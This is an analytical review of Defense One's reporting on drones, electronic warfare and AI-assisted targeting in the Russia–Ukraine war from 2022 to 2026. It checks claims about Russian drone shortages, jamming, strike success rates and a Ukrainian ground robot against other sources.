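# Defense One's reporting on drones and autonomy in the Russia–Ukraine war

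## Defense One and its first reports on drones and AI in Ukraine, 2022

Defense One is a Washington-based online trade publication about the US military, written for officials, officers and contractors. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, its coverage of the war has focused largely on cheap drones, the radio interference that brings them down, and the software that helps them find targets. The first reports were about why Russia's drones were hardly seen in the first week of the invasion, even though Russia claimed one of the largest drone fleets in the world.

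### Owner, readers and income

Defense One went live in July 2013. A sister publication, Government Executive (2013), announced it the following month as a launch by Government Executive Media Group and its owner at the time, Atlantic Media. Atlantic Media sold a controlling stake in the group to Growth Catalyst Partners, a private-equity firm, according to MediaPost's *Atlantic Media's Government Executive Media Group Sells Controlling Stake*. The group is now called GovExec. According to MediaPost's *GovExec Acquires Forecast International, Expands Defense Portfolio*, the sale took place in March 2020 and was followed by eleven acquisitions, nearly all of them research and data businesses.

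Figures for Defense One's readership come almost entirely from its publisher, GovExec. *Award-Winning Journalists Tara Copp, Jacqueline Feldscher, Jen Hlad, and Caitlin Kenney Join* (2021) says that 77% of the audience works in the executive branch, Congress or the military. *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023) reports well over a million page views a month. The only outside check is from the site's early years, when it claimed more than 600,000 visitors a month but comScore, an audience-measurement company, considered its traffic too low to measure, according to Digiday's *Atlantic Media takes a page from Quartz with Defense One*. A small readership of influential people is plausible, but nobody outside the company seems to have counted it.

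The same Digiday profile describes a business based on advertising, sponsored articles and, above all, events, with the arms maker Northrop Grumman among the advertisers. Booz Allen Hamilton, Raytheon, Leonardo DRS and NVIDIA sponsored articles on Defense One between 2018 and 2020, and another sponsored article there promoted autonomous systems for military aviation. In *Make News, Not Noise*, a pitch to marketers, GovExec vice president Rose (2025) advised them to place their material on trusted news sites and benefit from the "halo effect". By February 2026, GovExec (2026) was describing itself as a sales and marketing intelligence company focused on events, research and membership, but it did not say how much each line of business earns.

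Defense One labels sponsored pieces, and there is no sign that an advertiser shaped a story about Ukraine. Its conferences are more likely to affect whom it quotes, because its newsroom hears a good deal from the officials and vendors they are staged for.

Patrick Tucker, the science and technology editor, works on both sides of that arrangement. His Defense One biography lists nine years as deputy editor of *The Futurist* and a book on prediction, *The Naked Future*. GovExec gave him a larger programme of reporting and a quarterly event series on military AI, Genius Machines, according to its announcement *Defense One Announces Promotions Across Editorial Team* (2023). The invitation to Defense One's *Genius Machines 2025* (2025), which had a sponsor and a speaker from Scale AI, included this warning about AI: "Those who hesitate will be left behind." Tucker was still reporting on the war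 in mid-2026, when his *How the U.K. is helping Ukraine hit Russian targets* (2026) described allies moving from donating missiles to donating designs.

### What the terms mean

An uncrewed system is an air, land or sea vehicle with no one aboard, steered remotely or by software. Most of those in Ukraine are small aircraft, and their most important job has been reconnaissance. *Russia's Use of Uncrewed Systems in Ukraine* (Edmonds and Bendett, 2023), a study for the research organisation CNA, describes how Russian forces are supposed to use drones to direct artillery. The drone finds a target, such as a rocket launcher, and sends its position to a command post. Officers there decide whether to strike and assign an artillery battery. When the battery fires, the drone's crew watches where the shells land and corrects the aim.

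An FPV (first-person-view) drone carries out the strike itself. Its pilot steers it using live video from its camera, often straight into the target. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Evolution Not Revolution*, a review for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put its range at roughly six times that of the most advanced antitank weapons. But it carries little explosive and needs a skilled pilot to guide it all the way to the target.

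Electronic warfare (EW), which is any use of radio signals to detect, disrupt or deceive an enemy's equipment, exploits that dependence on a pilot. A typical drone relies on a radio link to its operator for commands and video, and on navigation satellites for its position. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequency as one of these signals. If the noise reaches the receiver more strongly than the real signal does, the pilot loses the video or the drone loses its position. Listening for the radio link can also reveal the location of the pilot, who has to stay fairly close. Pettyjohn judged EW the most effective defence against drones. Both armies mostly responded by buying more cheap drones, because hardening each one against interference would have raised its price.

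The other response is to make drones less dependent on the link through "autonomy", a word people use for very different functions. Software may navigate, for instance by holding a course when the signal drops. It may recognise objects in the camera image and classify one as a tank. It may also choose which object to attack, or carry out the strike. A drone can have any of these functions without the rest. Terminal guidance, for example, steers a drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. A human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, and "on the loop" if the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Defense Department draws similar distinctions in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

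### Why Russian drones seemed absent

In the first days of the invasion, Russian columns drove into ambushes that a small reconnaissance drone should have revealed. Defense One's *Where Are Russia's Drones?*, a commentary from the start of March 2022, examined the drones' apparent absence. Russian forces had practised with such drones for years in Syria and eastern Ukraine, so inexperience did not explain it.

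The commentary offered three other explanations for the apparent absence of Russian drones. Ukrainian air defences and electronic warfare were still working and might be interfering with them. The Russian defence ministry had only recently approved the purchase of larger, more capable models. The third possibility was that the drones were present but going unnoticed, because most Russian models are small, soldiers launch some of them by hand, and they are nearly invisible at their usual height of a mile to a mile and a half. There was a little evidence for this. The president of Belarus had mentioned reconnaissance drones over Ukraine in the first hours of the invasion, and the Ukrainian military had reported using counter-drone systems near Mariupol on 24 February.

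CNA's Edmonds and Bendett later put the slow start down to Russia's plan for the war, a reason the commentary had left out. Russia's leaders expected Kyiv to fall quickly, so the army probably thought it would need few drones and did not organise their use. They hedge this with "likely" and "may", and they had no access to Russian planning, but their account fits the sequence of events well. The defence ministry counted around 2,000 drones in its fleet, and drone companies were attached to brigades and divisions across the army. Drone use increased once the campaign slowed into a war of attrition, even though Ukrainian forces were shooting many drones down.

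Samuel Bendett, one of the two, was already leaning this way in March. In Ward (2022), *The U.S. can’t stop Poland from giving Ukraine its MiGs*, he argued from the regular ambushes that units were flying no small drones at all, against their own doctrine, but added that drones had begun to appear in the past several days. A day later, in Schmitt and Philipps (2022), *Over Ukraine, Lumbering Turkish-Made Drones Are an Ominous Sign for Russia*, he suggested that commanders might be afraid of losing their drones.

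Of the three original explanations, late procurement holds up in hindsight, but only for large armed drones. Russia probably had no more than several dozen Forpost-R and Orion drones when it went to war, and Edmonds and Bendett found that they had limited impact on the initial operations. Late procurement doesn't account for the small reconnaissance drones, the commentary's main subject. The explanation based on Ukrainian defences also applies to the large models, which had little protection. After some early combat sorties, the Russian military seems to have kept them to reconnaissance for fear of losing more.

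Observers did miss some of the drones. Images from as early as March 2022 show strikes with Krasnopol, an artillery shell that homes in on a target marked by a laser. The CNA analysts infer that Russian units had a suitable platform for marking targets, such as the Orlan-30 drone, within weeks of the invasion. But missed sightings don't explain the ambushes, because even a drone too small for journalists to spot would have warned the column beneath it.

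### Whether Russia was running out

In July, *Russia Seems to Be Running Low on Drones* (Tucker, 2022) based its case on two developments and an expert's estimate. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had announced that Iran was preparing to send Russia "several hundred" drones, some able to carry weapons, and regional officials in Russia were promising to buy quadcopters for the army out of their general budgets. Bendett estimated that Russia had lost dozens of its Orlan-10 drones early in the war, along with a single-digit number of Orions, which was still a large share of a small fleet.

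In the article, Tucker mistakenly called the Orlan-10 Russia's signature strike drone. It is mainly a cheap, rudimentary reconnaissance aircraft that finds targets for artillery. An armed version exists, but Russian media showed it only a few times that summer, and Edmonds and Bendett saw no evidence that Russia could field it in large numbers.

Other sources also pointed to a shortage. Britain's defence ministry had suggested in May that Russia might be short of reconnaissance drones, as Fox News' *Russia remains on their 'back foot and losing' in Eastern Ukraine* reported. Bendett and Edmonds (2022), in *Russian Military Autonomy in Ukraine*, a CNA paper cleared for release six days before Tucker's story, wrote of "diminishing stocks" and said Russian media had gone quiet about replacements. They also found that Orlan-10s were flying in large numbers and doing their job. In Schmitt, Gibbons-Neff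 and Ismay (2022), *As Russia Runs Low on Drones, Iran Plans to Step In*, Bendett said the Russians still had drones, but not all the types they needed, which is a better summary than Defense One's headline. The same New York Times article cited a finding by the Royal United Services Institute in London that Ukraine was losing drones too, with its surveillance drones surviving only about a week.

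These confirmations are less independent than they look, because the article and the studies partly reflect the views of the same man, Bendett. He was Tucker's expert, co-wrote both CNA studies, held a fellowship at CNAS and reviewed Pettyjohn's report in draft. His 2022 Nextgov speaker biography names Defense One among the outlets that carried his analysis. This doesn't make him wrong, and few people in Washington followed Russian drones as closely.

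Popular Science's *Why drones are critical for Russia's war in Ukraine* noted that Sullivan had said it was unclear whether Iran had delivered any drones yet, but deliveries did follow. Bendett had guessed that an order of that size meant mostly loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. The Iranian Shahed-131 and 136 went on to become a mainstay of Russian attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure. In September 2022 the Russian defence ministry admitted that most drones made in Russia did not meet its requirements, and it blamed weak domestic electronics. By Edmonds and Bendett's account, the Orlan-10 fleet was still depleted in December, though it continued to spot targets for the artillery.

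Russia then rebuilt its drone supply. Pettyjohn found that by February 2024 it had so many Orlan-10 and ZALA reconnaissance drones that Ukrainian troops sometimes did not bother to shoot at them, because they knew replacements would come. Tucker's article was right about the shortage in the summer of 2022, but it would have misled readers who used it to judge how long the shortage would last.

### What "AI" meant in April 2022

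Defense One's *AI Is Already Learning from Russia’s War in Ukraine, DOD Says*, published between the two drone stories, reported remarks by Maynard Holliday, who oversaw the Pentagon's modernisation priorities. The department was using machine learning to sort through large amounts of data, produce battlefield intelligence and study Russian tactics. The story did not concern weapons that pick their own targets. Everything the department gathered would go into a database that, in Holliday's words, "we can train and then war game on".

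According to the headline, AI was already learning from the war, but in that remark Holliday spoke of an after-action analysis that the department would be doing. The war games were even further off. He described work with a Navy laboratory in San Diego to simulate how adversaries might behave with the technology of 2025 or 2030, whereas most war games assume current technology.

The article relied on Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had earlier worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon, to explain what AI was doing at the time. Allen's reference point was Project Maven, which the public learned about in 2017. Maven began as image-recognition software that found and tracked particular objects in drone footage, so that analysts didn't have to watch hours of video to find them. Allen said such tools had improved a great deal by 2022, and the military had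 started to use them on satellite pictures as well. In the terms set out above, these tools perform recognition. They help a person understand what is happening on the ground and have no part in choosing or striking targets.

Tucker drew a stronger conclusion than Allen's quoted words support, writing that AI applied to public imagery was producing critical information to help Ukraine thwart Russian attacks. Allen was quoted as saying that AI had become more capable and more widespread in American intelligence work, and that the Pentagon and its allies were taking advantage of what had been built over the past five years. The remark that AI had been quite useful for tracking events in Ukraine is in Tucker's words, not in a direct quotation. Tucker also acknowledged that how much intelligence the United States was passing to Ukraine was a matter of conjecture.

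All of this reporting came from one afternoon. The agenda that Nextgov (2022) published for 21 April shows Tucker interviewing Holliday in the opening keynote of that year's Genius Machines summit and later moderating a panel with Allen and Bendett, the only other people the article quotes. The article discloses that Holliday was speaking at Defense One's own event. HP and Intel sponsored a separate session. The article quotes no one from outside the event, such as a Ukrainian officer, who could say whether the intelligence arrived and was useful.

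Talk that spring of AI inside the weapons themselves centred on two Russian loitering munitions, the KUB and the Lancet. The KUB's manufacturer claimed that AI was part of its drones' operating systems, and advertising for the Lancet called it "highly autonomous" in identifying and destroying targets. Bendett and Edmonds found little technical evidence for either claim, and several KUBs seemed to have crashed without exploding. Russian experts described operators steering the Lancet into position by hand, using coordinates from a second drone overhead. In early 2024, Pettyjohn judged that people still piloted most drones on both sides and that AI was probably giving only limited help in hitting targets, despite the two armies' claims.

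## Jamming and the move to onboard targeting, 2023–2025

At the start of 2024, Russian jammers were bringing down many of Ukraine's radio-controlled drones, and American satellite-guided weapons were missing their targets too. Defense One covered the American side of the problem in a series of articles in 2024 and 2025. Meanwhile, Ukrainian developers were working on drones that could finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot.

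### American weapons under jamming

In April 2024 Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told a think-tank audience that a weapon the United States had rushed to develop for Ukraine had failed to hit its targets. He said that when such weapons don't work for the Ukrainians, "they'll try it three times and they'll just throw it aside". LaPlante didn't name the weapon. Defense One's *Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says* (2024) relied on Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, to identify it. He thought it was very likely the Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb, a GPS-guided weapon with a range of 90 miles. Its maker, Boeing, did not confirm this. LaPlante blamed electronic warfare for only part of the failure, but the headline omits that qualification.

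The article's most alarming figure is for Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell whose effectiveness reportedly fell from 70% to 6% in a few months. Daniel Patt, also of Hudson, gave the figure to Congress, citing Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, who had interviewed Ukrainian commanders. The article doesn't define effectiveness or give the number of shells. A steep fall is easy to believe, since LaPlante was admitting to a failure of his own department's weapons, but 6% is too precise for third-hand evidence without these details.

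Clark blamed "spoofers", which transmit a false position instead of noise. Satellite signals are so weak on arrival that a stronger false one overrides them and sends the shell to the wrong place. An FPV drone fails for a different reason, losing the link to its pilot, so a remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other.

Small American drones suffered from both. In the same month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian users found them expensive and glitchy, according to Kyiv Independent's *WSJ: Small US-made drones perform poorly in Ukraine*. One manufacturer, Skydio, later explained its failure to Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, for her March 2025 Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Skydio had built its X2 drone to US military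 requirements from the early 2010s, with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, where jamming was rare. The drone's radio used fixed frequencies, so Russian units could easily block it.

Patrick Tucker reported in *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW* (Defense One, 31 October 2024) that Ukrainian special operators had used the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone from the San Diego company Shield AI, after jamming defeated their other drones that August. According to Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, the V-BAT flew about 100 km beyond the front, found Buk air-defence missiles and passed their position to a rocket battery, which destroyed them. Tucker had also obtained a Ukrainian military report on the drone's tests in June, and a Ukrainian operator had backed up the story in The Wall Street Journal.

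Tseng gave a somewhat different account the next year. In Defense One's *Pentagon pushes US dronemakers to innovate as quickly as Ukraine does* (2025), he recalled that Russian GPS jamming in August 2024 had hurt Ukraine's ability to target missile systems, and that his engineers in the United States had worked through the night and sent new software to the front within 24 hours. The 2024 article described the V-BAT as already able to withstand jamming and did not mention an overnight repair. Both accounts could be true if the August jamming was new, but the 2024 article made the V-BAT seem more finished than it was.

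The V-BAT was also a poor guide to what autonomy could do. By Bondar's account, the aircraft that arrived in early summer coped with jamming by changing frequencies and using stronger radio links, and later demonstrations added software that works out its position without GPS. These measures maintained its communications and navigation, while other weapons carried out the strikes. Fortune (2025) later reported the company's own count of more than 35 missions and 200 targets for 2025, or about three missions a month for an aircraft that costs around a million dollars.

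By December 2025 the tone was gloomier. In Defense One's *Ukraine is helping the US catch up with modern warfare—for now* (2025), a foreign intelligence official called many of the American drones in Ukraine "duds", and a former Ukrainian officer who now helps Kyiv buy drones thought most had performed worse over the past year. Both men were anonymous, and Kyiv was hoping to sell its own drones to Washington. The article's explanation, that American drones are rarely tested against jamming, is easier to check. Few American test ranges allow jamming because it disrupts mobile phones, and the military used none at its August trials in Indiana. When the Pentagon did test long-range attack drones against jamming, in Alaska, C4ISRNET's *Jammed and confused Alaska trial shows pitfalls of fielding US drones* (2025) described similar problems. Defense One's main example, Skydio again, was dated,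 since by then the company had shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine and had a newer model, the X10D, that the company said could resist jamming.

### Replicator

The Pentagon's plan for catching up was Replicator. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it on 28 August 2023 and promised to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months (Klare 2023, *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*). Replicator was meant to offset China's larger forces, but it was modeled on Ukraine. According to The Cipher Brief's *DoD’s Replicator Drone Concept Builds on Lessons Learned in Ukraine*, Hicks spoke of "building on what we've seen" there, meaning cheap, expendable systems.

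A year later Defense One's *Replicator passes a milestone as some troops complete training* (2024) reported that some units had finished training with the new drones and that the Pentagon had begun testing them in possible combat scenarios. Its source for the milestone was Hicks, who was speaking about her own programme at an industry event. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also praised Replicator, testifying in June 2025 that it had made "enormous strides", according to Responsible Statecraft. The deadline passed that August. The Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, found that the department had fielded hundreds of systems, according to WTMA's *Trump pushes massive drone surge despite Replicator issues* (2025). Some troops had completed their training, but this was little indication of whether the programme would reach its target.

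That June, Trent Emeneker of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had told Defense One that a programme the department considered fast took five years to begin building a prototype. Ukrainian units were changing their drones within weeks.

### Why jamming favoured software on the drone

An FPV attack depends on the radio link most in its last seconds, when the link is also most likely to fail. CSIS lists several reasons. Russian units place portable jammers beside valuable equipment, each with a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings block the signal. The video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, enough to miss a moving truck. Ukraine's own jammers also disrupt the link.

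Terminal guidance makes the link unnecessary at that point. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of the target, finds it in the video and locks on. Software then tracks the target between camera images and steers the drone towards it. Bondar says in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) that terminal guidance covers the final 100 to 1,000 metres. If the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's radius, the jammer can no longer stop the drone by breaking the link. The drone will probably hit the tank, though not necessarily its weakest part.

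Software can hold a target in this way without knowing what it is. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to the focus tracking on a camera, which will follow a dog or a bus equally well. Target recognition is harder because the software has to label what it sees. Bondar found that such software could pick out equipment at an average of 1 km in combat, but she told the Kyiv Independent that nobody had found a way to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Choosing what to attack is a further step, which Ukrainian forces left to the pilot. Under the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if it makes that choice itself.

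People in Ukraine often call anything without a crew "autonomous." The Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine sends against Russian oil refineries, uses software to fly parts of the route, but the final approach is mainly manual. This is almost the opposite of how an FPV with terminal guidance works.

### The success rates

Bondar's best-known finding is that drone strikes succeed about 10 to 20% of the time without autonomous navigation and about 70 to 80% with it. If each drone has the same independent chance *p* of hitting, a hit takes 1/*p* drones on average. The table applies this formula to all the rates she gives.

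| Rate in the CSIS study | Success | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Most small, cheap FPV missions | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

She counts eight or nine drones per target without the software and one or two with it. Eight or nine implies a success rate of 11 to 12.5%, near the bottom of her range, and one or two fits 70 to 80% well. This consistency is weak support, because the counts may just be the same percentages expressed differently.

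The study's summary of the gain as "three to four times" is less consistent, because it holds only if the starting rate is 20%. Reaching the same final rate would be a seven- or eightfold gain from 10%, but only 1.4 to 2.7 times for a highly skilled pilot. Comparing novices without the software to experts with it would therefore show a large gain even if the software did little, and the study doesn't report who flew which drones.

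Breaking Defense went further, reporting Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025 and concluding that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That overstates the gain, because if half of a fleet of unchanged size hits three or four times as often, total hits rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

In mid-2026, Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* described the TFL-1, a guidance module that takes over after a person has selected the target. Its Ukrainian maker, The Fourth Law, claims that the module makes a drone four times more likely to hit. Defense One properly attributed the claim to the company but offered no test of it. The figure probably comes from the Kyiv Independent article, in which the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, cited preliminary results from a single brigade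 whose hit rate had risen from 20% to 80%.

The 20% and 80% figures match the upper ends of Bondar's two ranges in the CSIS study, but they may not be independent confirmation, because Azhnyuk was one of her interviewees. Her figures come from conversations with soldiers and manufacturers, several of whom agreed that they were right, and The Fourth Law may have been among them. Neither source gives a number of flights, a definition of a hit or a comparison under the same jamming. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

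A rise in the hit rate from 20% to 80% is also hard to attribute to terminal guidance alone, because guidance begins only when the pilot has found the target and can't save a drone that crashes or loses its signal earlier. Of every 100 drones launched, 80 used to miss. If 80 now hit, at least 60 of those misses must have happened after the pilot could have locked on. That is possible where jammers sit beside the target, but much less plausible where they line the front and cut off drones soon after launch. Some guidance modules also hold a drone's course through a jammed stretch, which would prevent a few of the earlier losses. Or the brigade may have counted only drones that got close enough to lock on, in which case 80% is a good result but a commander can't use it to work out how many drones to launch.

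All this evidence came from a small part of the fleet. Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and Bondar could identify only 10,000 with AI guidance, about 0.5 per cent, though she cautioned the real number might be much higher. In November 2024, a Ukrainian minister said the government had ordered its first 3,000 FPV drones with machine vision and had only just opened the tender for 10,000 more, according to the Snake Island Institute.

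### A cable or a lock

Three months after Bondar's study, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington group that tracks the fighting, published a much less optimistic assessment, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The institute found that neither army was using AI drones at scale and that drones with machine vision still relied on a person to identify the target. Bondar had also said that a person still identified the target, but the two studies differ on how well the software worked.

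The institute quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine-vision drones for almost two years. In May 2025 he called the technology "raw". He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but the small quadcopters at the front struggled to get within range of targets, had trouble following moving ones and could not recognise targets from 500 metres. The previous summer, the head of another drone company had complained of weak guidance algorithms and of Russian jammers spread along the front line instead of around the targets. Russia had similar trouble. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris.

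The institute reported one apparent exception to human targeting, a Russian drone that flew in groups of two to six and supposedly selected targets without an operator's approval. The drone was still being tested, and the report that it flew in groups came from one Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert.

Both armies had meanwhile found a simpler answer in fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable that carries video back to the pilot and commands out to the drone. There is no radio signal to jam, so the pilot keeps control and a clear picture until impact. Russian forces began using these drones effectively in mid-2024, and by the following spring Ukraine was concentrating on them too, according to a Ukrainian company commander whom the institute cites. For an FPV pilot in 2025, this was a strong argument against AI guidance, because the cable solved the same problem with decades-old technology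 and without a target-recognition algorithm.

The cable limits a drone's range, and the software later proved most useful at long distances. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, from late 2025, a pilot with Ukraine's 58th brigade described hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 km away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes a strike by another brigade at about the same range, in which the drone stayed locked on its target despite an intermittent radio link. In May 2026 the newsletter Trench Art judged that AI guidance was only beginning to shape the battlefield. Two months later, its *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* reported that such drones were battering Russian supply lines.

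Most of Russia's small FPV drones now use cable, according to Trench Art's *How Russia Built A Jam-Proof Drone Force*, while its heavier attack drones fly too far for cable and depend on networks of linked radios. Ukraine also uses cable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. The manufacturer who called onboard targeting raw had already said that it worked better on longer flights, so the later strikes support his view as much as they counter it. The accounts of those strikes also come from pilots and commanders describing successful attacks. Nobody has published the failures, so the 70 to 80% remains an estimate from people who use or sell the software.

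## Reports of robots holding ground and of Ukraine gaining, 2026

Patrick Tucker made increasingly strong claims about Ukraine's robots over the spring and summer of 2026. In May he reported that a single ground robot had defended a road junction for 45 days. In a later article, from a conference in Prague, he credited AI and robotics with turning the war, and in July he released a short film, *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*. The May report is mostly accurate, although the word "defended" needs explanation. Russia's advance stalled that year, but for several reasons besides robots, and the war was still going on in December.

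### Forty-five days at an intersection

Washington Technology, Defense One's sister site, also carried the May article, under the title *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*. The robot was a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked buggy with a heavy machine gun, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. Its operator sat about 10 km away. Drones monitored the junction for Russian movement, and the operator opened fire once someone had confirmed the threat. A spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps told Tucker that the robot had disrupted every attempted breakthrough without any Ukrainian deaths.

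The corps acknowledged the robot's limits. Batteries never last long enough, so crews fit larger ones or keep two to four for each vehicle. Ammunition also runs short. The robot carries 300 rounds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, and a gun of that type can fire them all in about 40 seconds. Operators take time to train because ground vehicles meet far more obstacles than aerial ones. Recruits from civilian jobs often need up to six weeks, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*.

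Most ground robots carry supplies or evacuate the wounded. Tucker cited the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska, who wrote that they now did 80% of logistics work on the front lines. That figure may describe only part of the army. In November a battalion commander gave the same percentage for the 3rd Army Corps alone, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). That corps has its own company of combat robots, so it is unlikely to be typical. Ukraine's defence minister counted more than 7,000 robot missions in one month, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The front is over 1,000 km long, so that is roughly one trip a day for every four or five kilometres. This seems too few for 80% of all supply, unless the percentage covers only the last and most dangerous stretch or the number of missions has since grown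 a lot.

### What "held a position" meant

By May, the mission had been public for about six months. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media had covered it in mid-November 2025, when the commander of the robot company, Mykola "Makar" Zinkevych, described it in an interview with DevDroid. In that account, as Defence Leaders reported it, the robot drove to the junction each day and withdrew to cover each evening.

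Zinkevych gave a different account two months later, in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought*. The robot had served at several positions, wherever a local command post asked for it, and left every two days for maintenance by a crew about 4 km behind the line. Maintenance took four hours at first, then two after the unit bought spare batteries. By this account, the robot was away only 4 to 8% of the time, whereas a robot that withdraws every evening is away perhaps half the time. Both accounts could be true if the robot spent its nights under cover close to the position. In neither account did it stand guard at one junction for "45 consecutive days", the phrase in the army's own announcement, ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025).

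Accounts also differ on the dates. Tucker's source placed the mission "last summer". Business Insider placed it in December, when the corps released its video, but that is impossible if newspapers were describing the mission in November. A 45-day mission that had finished by mid-November must have begun by about 1 October. The robot company dates from August, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, or September, according to Business Insider. The mission therefore probably began in late summer at the earliest and ran into the autumn.

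The wrong month is a minor error, but it shows how little checking was done. Every account traces back to the unit, its corps or the manufacturer. The unit kept the location secret, and none of the accounts gives the number of attacks or of Russian soldiers. Nasha Niva, a Belarusian outlet relaying The Telegraph, reported that the Russians never realised they were fighting a machine and never hit it. If so, they may not have been attacking very hard, although UNITED24 Media mentions several failed attempts to destroy it.

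The robot covered a junction with fire and discouraged anyone from crossing. This was valuable because it kept soldiers out of one of the most dangerous jobs in the war. But infantry could have stayed there overnight and kept fighting after losing radio contact. Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist quoted in RUSI's *'Robots don't bleed'*, thought ground robots would struggle to hold territory, much like tanks without infantry. Ukrainian units seem to assume the same. 404 Media recounts an assault north of Kharkiv in which the Khartiya brigade took a position with about 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots, then sent people in to secure it.

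Very little of the 45-day mission was autonomous. People watched the drone video, confirmed the targets and fired the gun. DevDroid says the robot can use AI to set its own course, but Business Insider found it unclear how much of the navigation and fighting it could do by itself. OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly says that an "AI system directly engaged enemy forces". Tucker called the robot remote-controlled.

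### The argument from Prague

Tucker reported from GLOBSEC, a security conference in Prague, that a small but growing number of European officials and analysts thought Ukraine might be on a path to victory. Defense One said the "core reason" was Ukraine's "fierce focus on AI and robotics".

Russia has more men to draw on than Ukraine, and large signing bonuses have brought hundreds of thousands of them into the army. Tucker argues that this advantage disappears if Ukrainian strike drones kill soldiers faster than Russia can replace them. Mid-range drones also hit the vehicles that bring troops and supplies to the front, which makes Russia's recruits harder to move and feed. Longer-range drones hit oil facilities and threaten the export income that pays for the war. Russia could in principle copy all of this, but Tucker says Ukraine was more willing to rebuild its doctrine, procurement and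 resupply around such machines, and gave its units unusual freedom to experiment. Ukraine was also linking sensors and interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight, into a single network.

Most of the people Tucker quoted had a stake in this story. Davyd Aloian, deputy secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, speaks for a government that needs foreign aid and wants foreign investors in its arms industry. Serhii Kupriienko runs Swarmer, a drone company, and advised other countries that the answer is "always AI solutions". The Estonian foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, wants Ukraine in the European Union and eventually NATO, where its army would help protect Estonia. He cited the Victory Day parade on 9 May, which Putin held without tanks or missiles, as evidence of Russian weakness. Luxembourg's deputy prime minister, Xavier Bettel, spoke about Ukrainian resilience.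 Tucker did not quote Tsahkna or Bettel on whether robots caused the change.

He also cited a more detached source, the Institute for the Study of War. Its analysts had written that week that drone strikes were limiting Russia's ability to move and supply its troops. The institute favours more aid to Ukraine, but it publishes its evidence.

### Were robots the cause?

The manpower argument has become stronger since. In May the evidence was mixed. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) found that since December 2025 Russia had reportedly been losing more soldiers than it recruited. Much of the evidence for this came from Ukrainian officials, though Western officials had also told Bloomberg of a shortfall of about 9,000 in January. The Kyiv Independent's *Is Ukraine starting to win the war again?*, an analysis from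 the same spring, put recruitment at 30,000 to 35,000 a month and concluded that this was enough to sustain Russia's losses.

By autumn, Russia probably wasn't recruiting enough soldiers to replace its losses. Ukraine's General Staff counted 54,400 Russians killed or seriously wounded in October, a record at the time, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), and 68,104 in November. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, compared the November figure with economist Janis Kluge's estimate, based on Russian finance ministry data, that Russia was signing about 29,000 new contracts a month. The casualty figures come from Russia's enemy, and some of the wounded will return to duty, but even half of November's total would exceed recruitment.

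Drones cause around 80% of casualties on both sides, according to the Kyiv Independent. That supports Tucker's point about strike drones better than his point about AI, because FPV pilots can inflict such losses without help from software.

His strongest example of AI's usefulness is the Hornet, a cheap American-made attack drone with a range of 150 km. In May, Ukrainian crews were using it to patrol the roads that supply Russian forces in the south. Russian military bloggers thought it got through jamming because of its AI and its connection to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. They had good reason to study it closely, but they were on the side under attack and couldn't easily separate the software's contribution from the satellite link's.

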